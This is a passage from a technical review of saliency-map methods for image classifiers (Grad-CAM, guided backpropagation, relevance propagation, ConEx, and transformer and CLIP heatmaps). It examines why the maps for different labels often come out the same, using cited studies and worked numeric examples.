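| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated Gradients | 54% | 50% |

Guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps did worst but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Those who saw the concept maps rated them the least clear of the five.

The new method clearly helped, but the border occupies a separate part of the image, so the question was mainly about location. The study did not test whether people could tell if the model was using colour or shape within one region, which is the problem in the woodpecker example. Participants also knew in advance which flaw to look for.

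The explanation still depends on a person's guess about what a set of examples has in common. It also works best if each filter stands for one concept. Achtibat and colleagues assume this for simplicity but acknowledge that concepts generally involve sets of filters. The filters' shares are single scores that add up to a total, so they can't show whether the red spot counts only when the dots are present. The problem of the product and the sum therefore applies to filters too.

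To find out how much a group of filters mattered, Achtibat and colleagues had to switch them off. Using a photograph of a safe with a watermark, they switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its top labels. The filters had helped the network recognise the safe, but the label did not depend on them.

### ConEx

A more recent method begins with words. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, build their maps as follows:

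1. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill.
2. An image segmentation program looks for each attribute in photographs of the class and outlines it. The method keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the photographs and pass a test of how well the outlines cover the object.
3. The classifier processes 100 outlined examples of the attribute and 100 of other attributes. Subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first gives a direction that stands for the concept.
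4. For a new photograph, the method maps where the activations match this direction, and multiplies the result by the relevance of each place to the target class.
5. It blacks out the places that match the concept and measures the fall in the probability of the class, $p_c$. That fall sets the concept's weight in the final map:

$$w_k = \frac{p_c(x) - p_c(x \text{ without concept } k)}{p_c(x)}$$

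In a study, 58 participants each saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five sets of examples. They picked correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, two earlier concept methods. Participants could choose up to three sets, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 20% expected from a single guess. They also rated the lists of concepts for ten classes at 8.3 out of 10 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the class.

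These results show that people can recognise the concepts, but not that they can work out how the classifier reached its label. A list of attributes can describe hornbills perfectly even if the classifier uses something else. The matching study also had no group that saw plain saliency maps.

Calling a feature "yellow beak" can imply more than the method has established. The example beaks share both a colour and a shape, and blacking out the beak removes both. A large fall in probability therefore shows that the region mattered, but not whether a red beak would have worked as well. Changing only the hue, as Nauta and colleagues did, would test that.

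ConEx also limits what an explanation can contain. Its concepts come from a list of what a class ought to look like, and its filter tends to keep concepts that lie on the object. If a classifier relied on a watermark in the corner, "watermark" would probably not be on the list. Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-like concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. That would improve a classifier, but in an explanation it could hide a cue the classifier uses. For vision transformers, which are newer networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, ConEx can so far only rank concepts for a whole class, not map them in a single image.

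### When location is enough

Even if all of this is true, one can argue that location is a partial explanation, and that partial explanations are normal. An investigator who traces a fire to a faulty kettle has explained something, even without saying how the kettle failed. Stammer and colleagues take a similar view and call maps of the input an important first step. This is a good argument against the claim that a saliency map explains nothing, but whether its partial explanation is enough depends on what someone wants to know.

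Knowing where a model looks is enough when any use of that region would be a mistake. If a network relies on a black border or a watermark, its developer can recognise the fault without knowing whether the network responds to the letters, the brightness or the edges. This works only if the unwanted cue is in a separate part of the image. Stammer and colleagues distinguish datasets where this is true from the coloured digits, where the misleading cue shares its pixels with the correct evidence.

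Even in an exact map, a blank region may still affect the output, because a score of zero can result from two effects that cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as proof that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then testing it directly. For example, one can test whether a classifier ignores a region by changing the region in many ways and checking whether the output changes.

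## How often different labels get the same map

Measuring class sensitivity can test Rudin's claim that several labels often share one map. Class sensitivity is how much a method's map changes when the target class changes but the image and the model stay the same. A method with no class sensitivity would give a photograph of a husky the same map for "husky", "malamute" and "flute".

The observation is older than Rudin's paper. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) credits it to Mahendran and Vedaldi, who reported in 2016 that maps for different classes looked indistinguishable when made with gradients or two related methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation sets every negative signal to zero as it passes back through the network, which gives a cleaner picture but blocks much of the evidence against a class. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged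 the maps by eye, so their result showed that the problem existed but not how common it was.

### The most and least likely labels

Rebuffi and colleagues measured how similar the maps for two different labels are. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and used the network VGG16 to compute two maps of each, one for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest. For a photograph of a fence, the highest-scoring class was "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and the lowest was "black widow spider". They then computed the correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The lowest-scoring class is presumably not in the picture, so its map should have little in common with the other one.

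The correlation was close to 1 at every layer for guided backpropagation and for excitation backpropagation, which passes the target's score backwards through positive weights only. Correlations were closest to 0 for a contrastive version of excitation backpropagation, which also computes a map for "anything but this class" and subtracts it. Grad-CAM's correlations were negative, so regions bright on one map tended to be dark on the other. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM adds up positive and negative contributions from the filters, and that the network has learned to treat features of the likely class as evidence against the unlikely one.

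Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, made the same comparison on COCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of everyday scenes, with VGG16 and ResNet-50. Their correlations, averaged over both collections and both networks, were:

| Method | Correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 |
| Gradient | 0.46 |
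| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.01 |
| Occlusion | −0.10 |
| RISE | −0.24 |

RISE hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that leave the target label's score high. For one photograph, the most likely label was "cat" and the least likely was "bed". Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map for both, while occlusion and RISE each highlighted complementary regions for the two labels.

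The pattern also holds for time series, such as sensor recordings. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) tested nine methods on such data, and Grad-CAM was again the most class-sensitive. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients gave similar maps for the most and least likely classes on every dataset.

Whether very different labels share a map depends heavily on the method. Given these results, Rudin's husky and flute maps would be typical if they came from guided backpropagation, but unusual if they came from Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

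One weakness of these correlations is that they depend on whether the method keeps the signs of its scores. In the four-pixel classifier, the signed gradients are 3, −2, 4, 2 for "cat" and 1, 2, −4, 0 for "dog", and their correlation is −0.73. Taking absolute values changes it to 0.76. The effect is greater for gradient maps of the probabilities in a two-class problem. The two probabilities sum to one, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Their gradient maps are therefore exact opposites, and they become identical when the signs are dropped.

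Correlation also hides differences in overall strength between the maps, as rescaling each map separately does. If every score on the "flute" map were a hundredth of the matching score on the "husky" map, the correlation would still be 1.

A low correlation doesn't show that a method is good, either. Li and colleagues treat the check as necessary but not sufficient, and a program that drew random noise would score close to 0. To make maps differ more between labels, Rebuffi and colleagues propose adjusting the network with one small training step towards the target class before computing a map. This brought the correlations closer to 0 for nearly all methods, and in their example the map for the least likely class looked more random. That may be right for a class that isn't in the picture, but you can't tell from the correlation alone whether the map is right or the method has stopped working.

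### The predicted label and the runner-up

A person who doubts the label "husky" is more likely to suspect a malamute than a flute. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, therefore compared the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. They kept the top 5% of pixels on each map and measured how many the maps had in common:

$$F = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{k}$$

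Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two sets of top pixels and $k$ is the number of pixels in each set. An overlap of 1 means both maps have the same top pixels. Two sets chosen at random would have an overlap of about 0.05.

Williamson and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and four of its variants, which all combine feature maps from inside the network but weight them differently. For each of four networks they drew 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly. They then ran a statistical test whose null hypothesis was that the median overlap is at least 50%. A p-value below 0.05 rejects that hypothesis and counts as a pass. The results for networks trained on ImageNet were:

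| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |

Half of the 20 combinations of method and network failed. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM passed only on DenseNet. Williamson and colleagues' method, which removes evidence that the target shares with commonly confused classes, passed on all four networks.

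Failing this test doesn't prove that two maps are the same. A failure to reject a hypothesis may only mean that the data were inconclusive, which fits Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, with its p-value of 0.87. The other nine failures are evidence of substantial overlap, because they have p-values of 1, which in a one-sided test suggests that the overlaps were mostly above 50%. But a median overlap of 55% would produce the same p-value in a large sample, even though almost half of the top pixels would differ. The test therefore can't support the paper's description of the maps as "nearly identical".

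Passing also doesn't show much, because a method could pass easily with a median overlap of 45%, which is nine times what chance would produce. The choice of 5% as the cutoff matters too, because two sets of top pixels tend to overlap more as they grow. When Williamson and colleagues raised the cutoff to 10% and 15%, the overlap between their own method's maps rose on every network.

### Why Grad-CAM passes one test and fails the other

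Grad-CAM's maps distinguished the most likely class from the least likely one, but often failed to distinguish it from the second most likely class. The most likely explanation is that the top two classes are often similar. Löffler and colleagues point out that using the least likely class avoids pairs of similar classes.

A small example shows how this affects the map. Suppose a network's last layer has one filter that responds to a dog's face, on the left of the photograph, and another that responds to grass, on the right. Both have an activation of 1 in their own half and 0 in the other. Grad-CAM gives each filter one weight per class:

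| Target class | Weight of face filter | Weight of grass filter | Map, left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 3 | −1 | 3, 0 |
| Malamute | 2 | −1 | 2, 0 |
| Flute | −2 | 1 | 0, 1 |

The "husky" and "malamute" maps look the same after rescaling, because the face raises both classes' scores and the grass lowers them. The "flute" map is the reverse. Grad-CAM would look very class-sensitive if we measured the correlation between the "husky" and "flute" maps, and insensitive if we measured the overlap between the "husky" and "malamute" maps, even though the method is the same.

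The studies also used different photographs, networks and measures of similarity, and none made both comparisons on the same images, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. They all compared only two classes per image, so they don't test the strongest version of Rudin's claim, that the maps for all classes can be the same.

### The layer matters as much as the method

DenseNet was the only network on which every method passed. Williamson and colleagues first checked whether this was luck by training the network five more times from different random starting points on CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset. Every method passed each time.

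They first took the maps from DenseNet's last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels (feature maps) were active for a typical class. When they used the final normalisation layer instead, which is a little closer to the output, about 1,000 channels were active. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM then all failed with p-values of 1, and Score-CAM was the only one of the five standard methods that still passed. Changing only the layer could therefore turn distinct maps into overlapping ones for the same network and photographs.

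Williamson and colleagues conclude that the last convolution contains compact, class-specific features and is the better layer to map. But its maps may differ between labels because they leave out most of the evidence behind each label. Each convolution in this version of DenseNet adds only 32 channels to those it receives. The classifier uses all 1,920 channels that have accumulated by the end, while a map of the last convolution covers only the last 32.

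The choice of layer matters in other networks as well. Rebuffi and colleagues found that features are less class-specific in layers closer to the input, and that Grad-CAM gave meaningful maps only at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM gives each filter a single weight, so an early filter that responds to both dogs and cats contributes to the map at both animals, whichever label is being explained.

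### Maps with no target class

Some maps are the same for every label because no label enters the calculation. The most common example comes from vision transformers, which add a summary token to the sequence of image patches. This extra vector collects information from the patches and feeds the final classification. In each layer, the summary token has a query vector $q$ and each patch has a key vector $k_i$. The attention that the summary token gives to patch $i$ is

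$$a_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D}}}$$

where $D$ is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the patches and the summary token itself. Arranging these numbers in the order of the patches gives an attention map, which people often display as a heatmap over the photograph. The formula contains no class $c$, so a classifier with 1,000 labels has one map for all of them.

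DINO is an especially clear example, because its developers trained it without any labels. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) computed DINO's attention maps and classified the images with a separately trained layer. When they revealed only the squares with the most attention, a few at a time, the classifier kept most of its whole-image accuracy. So the maps were good at finding informative regions, but an image's map is the same for every label, whether the label is right or wrong and whether the classifier chose or rejected it.

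An attention map can be made to depend on a target class, for example by weighting the attention by the gradient of that class's score, as Grad-CAM weights feature maps. But transformers have no exact equivalent of a convolutional feature map, so adapting Grad-CAM requires choosing which numbers inside the network to use, which score to differentiate and how to combine the results. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a similar method to transformers, and found that most did not fully describe how they had adapted it. Readers of such a paper may be unable to tell how the target class was used to compute the heatmap, or how much the map would change with another label.

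### Heatmaps for things that are not in the picture

Image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP don't have a fixed list of labels. They convert a picture and a phrase into two vectors, called embeddings, and score how well the two match. The phrase acts as the target class, so a user can ask for a heatmap of anything, including something that isn't in the picture. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) studied heatmaps for such absent objects. In a photograph of a horse and a dog, for instance, standard methods produced a heatmap for "sheep" that highlighted the animals.

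They trace the problem to the embeddings of the words. Let $A$ be an object in the picture, $B$ an absent one, and $\theta$ the angle between their embeddings, each of length 1. The embedding of $B$ then splits into a part that points along $A$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$t_B = \cos\theta \; t_A + t_{B\perp A}$$

If the map depends linearly on the embedding of the phrase, the map splits in the same way:

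$$V_B = \cos\theta \; V_A + V_{B\perp A}$$

The "sheep" map therefore contains a faint copy of the "dog" map unless the two words have nothing in common ($\cos\theta = 0$). Bilgiç and colleagues computed $\cos\theta$ for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names. The lowest value was 0.10 and the average was 0.59.

The equation shows that the copy exists but not that it dominates. When $\cos\theta$ is 0.59, the part of the embedding at right angles is longer, at 0.81, and its contribution to the map could strengthen or cancel the copy. Several of the methods are also only approximately linear. In the data, more similar words did produce more false highlighting, but the correlation was between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the method, so word similarity accounts for at most about an eighth of the variation.

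Bilgiç and colleagues measured how well the maps separate present things from absent ones, using 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. For each photograph, they made one map with the correct word and one with the name of something absent. They then calculated how reliably the object's pixels on the correct map outscored all the other pixels on both maps. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The average across nine combinations of method and model was about 71, ranging from 53 for the AttentionCAM method applied to CLIP to 83 for a method applied to the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.

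One proposed remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, changes the phrase's embedding before computing the map. It removes the part that the phrase shares with a list of related concepts, such as lookalikes and things that often appear in the same scene. With a list written by a language model, the average score rose from about 71 to 76, mostly because the maps for the correct word improved. The overlap between the highlighted area and the object rose from 48% to 52% for correct words but stayed at 40% for absent ones, so false highlighting was still common by that measure.

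Bilgiç and colleagues also tested the maps on 200 people from 21 countries. They chose 50 photographs that each contained at least two kinds of object. For each one, they made maps for two objects that were present and one that was absent, using five methods, each with and without the remedy, for a total of 1,500 maps. Each participant judged 30 of them, plus one easy map as an attention check. Participants didn't know which word had produced a map, and had to say whether the model was focusing on the first object, the second or neither. After answering, they learned the correct word and rated how well the map had conveyed it.

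The remedy made people more accurate and more confident and raised their ratings of the maps, all by statistically significant amounts. But the choice of method accounted for over twice as much of the variation in accuracy as the remedy did. The remedy also had an advantage in the study that it would not always have in practice. Its list of concepts contained only the three objects in question, so it removed exactly the overlap that could confuse a participant. And participants only had to guess the word behind a map, which is easier than working out why a model preferred one word to another.

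### When two labels really depend on the same pixels

A method can give two labels the same map without being broken, because both labels may depend on the same evidence. Williamson and colleagues themselves expect the maps for "airplane" and "barbell" to differ more than those for "terrier" and "poodle". As with the husky and the malamute, both dog labels may depend on the face, and a method that made their maps differ would have to leave out real evidence.

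Their own results suggest that this can happen. They removed the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest in each image and recorded how far the network's confidence in its label fell. On VGG, the average drop was 13.2 percentage points for their class-sensitive method, 15.4 for LayerCAM and 14.7 for Score-CAM, although the last two had failed the overlap test on that network. Williamson and colleagues take this to mean that regions shared by several labels can matter more to the network's confidence than regions that set one label apart. The differences are small, and removing pixels creates unnatural images, but the results are a reason not to assume that less overlap makes a map better.

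An extreme case shows how little a faithful map may explain. Suppose a network computes one number from a dog's face, $s(x)$, and uses it for both breeds:

$$S_{\text{husky}}(x) = s(x) + 1 \qquad\qquad S_{\text{malamute}}(x) = s(x)$$

The gradient maps for the two breeds are identical, with or without signs, and so are the Integrated Gradients maps. Every value in them is correct, because each pixel affects both logits equally, and they show that the face matters to both. But the network always gives "husky" the higher logit because of the constant 1, which it might have learned from a training set with more huskies than malamutes. The maps can't show the effect of this constant because it isn't part of the photograph.

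In a less extreme network, the reason for each label is in the photograph, but both reasons are in the same place. If blue eyes raised the "husky" logit and brown eyes raised the "malamute" logit, an unsigned map would correctly highlight the eyes for both breeds.

Identical maps can therefore come from the method, the choice of layer or the network itself. Löffler and colleagues add that the classifier may have failed to learn features that separate the classes, in which case the identical maps indicate a problem with the model. One way to investigate is to change the highlighted region and record the logits for both labels. If hiding the dog's face lowers the "husky" and "malamute" logits by similar amounts, the network uses that region for both. If it lowers the "husky" logit and leaves the "flute" logit unchanged, a "flute" map that highlights the face is misleading.

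## Why maps for different labels come out the same

In Li and colleagues' comparison, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for a photograph's most and least likely labels, while Grad-CAM did not. Both methods explained the same networks, so the difference must come from the methods. Four mechanisms can give different labels the same map. Some methods redraw the photograph regardless of the label, and others turn every label's signal in the same direction. A large term shared by all the logits can obscure the part specific to one label. Finally, Grad-CAM builds every label's map from the same feature maps.

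### Guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Most convolutional networks apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to the units of each layer. Backpropagation sends a signal from the target logit back through these units. Let $y$ be a unit's input before ReLU and $R$ the signal that reaches the unit from the layer above. Three methods differ only in when they let $R$ through:

| Method | The unit passes $R$ back if |
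|---|---|
| Gradient map | $y > 0$ |
| DeconvNet | $R > 0$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $y > 0$ and $R > 0$ |

DeconvNet (Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution method) and guided backpropagation both produce much cleaner pictures than the gradient does, but these pictures hardly depend on the label. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

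Their main theorem concerns a small network with random weights, all drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The network has one layer of convolutional filters, then ReLU, then a layer that combines the results into logits. If there are enough filters, the guided backpropagation map for any class $k$ is roughly the image itself, up to a change of scale:

$$M_k(x) \approx x$$

Such a network has learned nothing about cats, yet its map of a cat photograph looks like the cat.

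The proof works on one patch of the image at a time. For a patch $p$, the map is a weighted sum of filters:

$$\sum_i \max(V_{ik}, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot p > 0]$$

Here $w_i$ is a filter and $V_{ik}$ is the weight that connects it to the logit of class $k$. The last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. The random filters that respond to a patch all have a positive component along it and random components in other directions, so the average of many of them is a multiple of the patch. The class weights average zero, but guided backpropagation sets the negative ones to zero, which raises the average to about 0.4 standard deviations for every class. The sum is therefore a multiple of the patch for every target class. Putting the patches back in place gives the image if the patches all have about the same overall brightness.

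Take a patch of two pixels with brightnesses 1 and 1, and four filters that respond to it:

| Filter | Weight for "husky" | Weight for "flute" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | −3 | 2 |
| **Gradient map** | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| **Guided backpropagation map** | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The gradient maps are exact opposites, but the guided backpropagation maps are identical and proportional to the patch. The positive weights balance exactly here because the example is contrived, but with many random filters they balance approximately.

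The filters also have to be small. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Far more units are needed if each one sees the whole image instead of a small patch. In their test, 70,000 such units gave a worse copy of a small photograph than 64 convolutional filters did.

DeconvNet gives only noise in this simple network, because it ignores which filters responded and the average of all random filters is zero. Many networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations. These layers send DeconvNet's signal back mostly through filters that responded, so DeconvNet recovers the image too. The plain gradient gives noise with or without max-pooling, which accurately reflects the network's random weights.

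The proof doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights aren't random. For those, Nie and colleagues offer a looser argument based on VGG-16. Its convolutional filters respond only to certain patterns, starting with edges, so some patches drop out of the map. The remaining signal passes through a layer of units whose incoming weights have nearly the same distribution, so each unit sends back nearly the same picture. Adding those pictures with positive weights gives the same result for every class, an outline of the object with much of the background missing. The evidence about the weights is thin, since it comes from histograms for two randomly chosen units.

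This supports Rudin's suggestion that maps look alike because they highlight edges, at least for these two methods. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps look very similar at first glance to the output of a simple edge detector, although the maps also leave out some background.

They then tested the trained network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, computing maps for two random classes for each. The distance between the two maps was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, so gradient maps did change with the class. Rebuffi and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi for the finding that gradient maps are insensitive to the class, but Nie and colleagues cite the same paper for the opposite finding.

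In another test, Nie and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to produce clean maps that still depend on the class. Their method, RectGrad, lets a signal through only if the signal times the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. They argue that the theorem's assumptions don't hold for RectGrad, and they report that its maps usually changed when small alterations to an image changed its label. Neither point shows that the maps depend on the class, because a method can fall outside the theorem and still be insensitive to the class, and altering the image is a different test from changing only the target.

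### Positive-only rules turn every label in one direction

A popular version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, the backward-sharing method described earlier, counts only positive contributions. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$ in the layer above, neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(z_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(z_{kj}, 0)}\, R_j$$

Excitation backpropagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition both use this rule. The target class enters the calculation only at the start, as a list with the target's logit in one place and zeros everywhere else.

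At each layer, the rule multiplies the list by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) proves that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every list into a multiple of one fixed list. Rescaling the map for display removes the scaling factor, so the map no longer depends on the target class.

The proof can be pictured as a shrinking cone. If the columns of the first matrix are drawn as arrows, they all lie in the same quadrant because none has a negative entry. Multiplying by the next matrix replaces each arrow with a mixture of the old ones in nonnegative amounts, so the new arrows lie between the old ones. The cone that contains them narrows at each step until only one direction is left.

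The matrix $A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ shows how fast this can happen. If (1, 0) stands for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", we can multiply each by $A$ repeatedly and compare the results using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way.

| Steps | "Cat" | "Dog" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
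| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |
| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

The two entries in each list always differ by 1, but their sum triples with every step, so the difference soon becomes invisible.

A step with negative entries can undo the mixing. After one step with $A$, the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ turns (2, 1) into (3, 0) and (1, 2) into (0, 3), which restores the original directions.

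The theorem applies only to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit in which no column is zero or orthogonal to another. VGG-16 has only 16 layers of weights, so the theorem alone can't show that its maps collapse. But in a simulation by Sixt and colleagues, using random non-negative matrices of similar sizes, seven steps were enough to reach a single direction, to within the computer's rounding error.

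They found the same in real networks. They used VGG-16 and the positive-only rule to make maps of one photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After they rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference, a measure of total absolute difference, was 0.000371.

For a broader test, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 photographs, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. Methods that collapse scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

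Sixt and colleagues also looked for where information about the class is lost. They replaced the signal at a late layer with two lists of random numbers and followed both back towards the image. With nearly all the modified rules, the cosine between the two signals rose to at least 0.99. With the positive-only rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers. RectGrad's maps also did not depend on the later layers, although Kim and colleagues had hoped they would.

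Convolutional layers slow the collapse because each filter mixes only nearby places. This affects a common compromise, which keeps negative contributions in the final layers and mostly drops them in the convolutional ones. With this compromise, the final layers of VGG-16 could change how bright each region was, but not which details stood out within it. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so a few 3 by 3 filters mix the whole picture, and the compromise didn't prevent the collapse.

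DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, was the only modified rule that passed. It compares the image with a reference image and keeps separate accounts of positive relevance $r^+$ and negative relevance $r^-$. At each layer, negative weights move relevance from one account to the other. For inputs that are higher than in the reference, the rule is

$$r^+_{\text{new}} = W_+^{\mathsf T}\, r^+ + W_-^{\mathsf T}\, r^-$$

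where $W_+$ and $W_-$ hold the positive and negative weights. Without the second term, each account would be a chain of matrices that behaves like a positive-only rule. Sixt and colleagues removed the crossing between the accounts, and DeepLIFT then collapsed as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the missing negative relevance causes the problem.

The original rule of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation keeps negative contributions and doesn't produce the same map for different labels. In ordinary ReLU networks, it equals gradient times input. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME also avoid this problem, because they either use the true gradient or use only the network's inputs and outputs.

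Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long because the standard datasets have one kind of object per image, so nobody needed a map for a second label. They also concede that the problem may sometimes do little harm. Researchers have used the positive-only rule to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where low-level features predict the disease and there is no second object to tell apart from the first. Even there, the map would be nearly the same for "healthy", so it can't show why the network classified the scan as "Alzheimer's".

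### Shared evidence that cancels in softmax

A method can also report every gradient correctly and still give two labels nearly the same map. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add any function of the image, $g(x)$, to all the logits without changing a single probability:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = P_c(x)$$

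Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit adds the gradient of $g$ to each logit's gradient. If the gradient of $g$ is large, it dominates the saliency map for every class.

Suppose the gradients of a four-pixel classifier are (11, 10, 0, 0) for "husky" and (10, 11, 0, 0) for "malamute", and that it has no other classes. The cosine between them is 220/221, or about 0.995, so the maps look the same. Adding a function to both logits changes the maps but not the classifier's behaviour:

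| Added to both logits | "Husky" map | "Malamute" map | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (11, 10, 0, 0) | (10, 11, 0, 0) | 0.995 |
| −10 × (pixel 1 + pixel 2) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 100 × pixel 3 | (11, 10, 100, 0) | (10, 11, 100, 0) | 0.9999 |

All three classifiers give the same probabilities for any given image. For the last classifier, both maps highlight the third pixel, which has no effect on the label. The difference between the two maps is (1, −1, 0, 0) in every row, so only the first two pixels affect the choice of breed. Brightening the first favours "husky" and brightening the second favours "malamute".

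A term cancels completely only if all the logits share it. If a dog's face raises the logits for "husky" and "malamute" but not "flute", it still affects the probabilities by making "flute" less likely. Whether a shared region counts as evidence therefore depends on which other labels were possible.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect in a real image classifier. The researchers altered a network so that one corner of its last pooling layer added the same amount to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits, which should have located a soccer ball, became badly distorted. Maps of the probabilities stayed the same, as did the network's output.

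Ordinary training doesn't discourage such a shared term, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct class, which the term doesn't change. *How to Probe* (2025) compares two simple classifiers built on the same network's features, with equal losses but different shared terms. Their relevance maps for "bighorn" looked clearly different. Binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, does penalise raising the scores of the wrong classes, so it favours features specific to one class.

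None of this shows that ordinary networks have a large shared term, only that they could have one. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves ask why gradient maps look so sensible if they could look like anything. They propose that a logit also measures how typical an image is of its class:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto e^{S_c(x)}$$

On this reading, a gradient map shows what would make the picture a more typical husky, not what separates a husky from a malamute. Much of what makes a photograph look natural is presumably the same for both breeds.

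To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 whose logits matched the distribution of real images better or worse than usual. They replaced the pixels that each map ranked least important and measured how much accuracy the network kept. The maps improved or worsened with the match. The better-matched network's gradients identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Improving the match lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't measure how much of an ordinary map comes from shared evidence.

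The problem affects any map of a single logit, including gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Maps of the probabilities, such as Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion maps, avoid it. But probability gradients have a weakness of their own. With two classes, the gradient of the "husky" probability is

$$\nabla P_{\text{husky}} = P_{\text{husky}}\,P_{\text{malamute}}\,(\nabla S_{\text{husky}} - \nabla S_{\text{malamute}})$$

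If the network is 99.9% sure of "husky", the factor in front is about 0.001. Srinivas and Fleuret warn of the same problem with gradients of the loss, which noise can easily dominate when the network is confident.

### Grad-CAM mixes the same feature maps for every label

Grad-CAM uses the true gradient and doesn't redraw the photograph, but the class has limited influence on its maps. Grad-CAM adds up the same feature maps for every class and changes only their weights. If only one feature map is active, every class gets either that map or a blank one. Two classes with proportional weights get the same map after rescaling. Williamson and colleagues note that later variants made the maps smoother or better at locating objects but didn't remove the overlap between classes.

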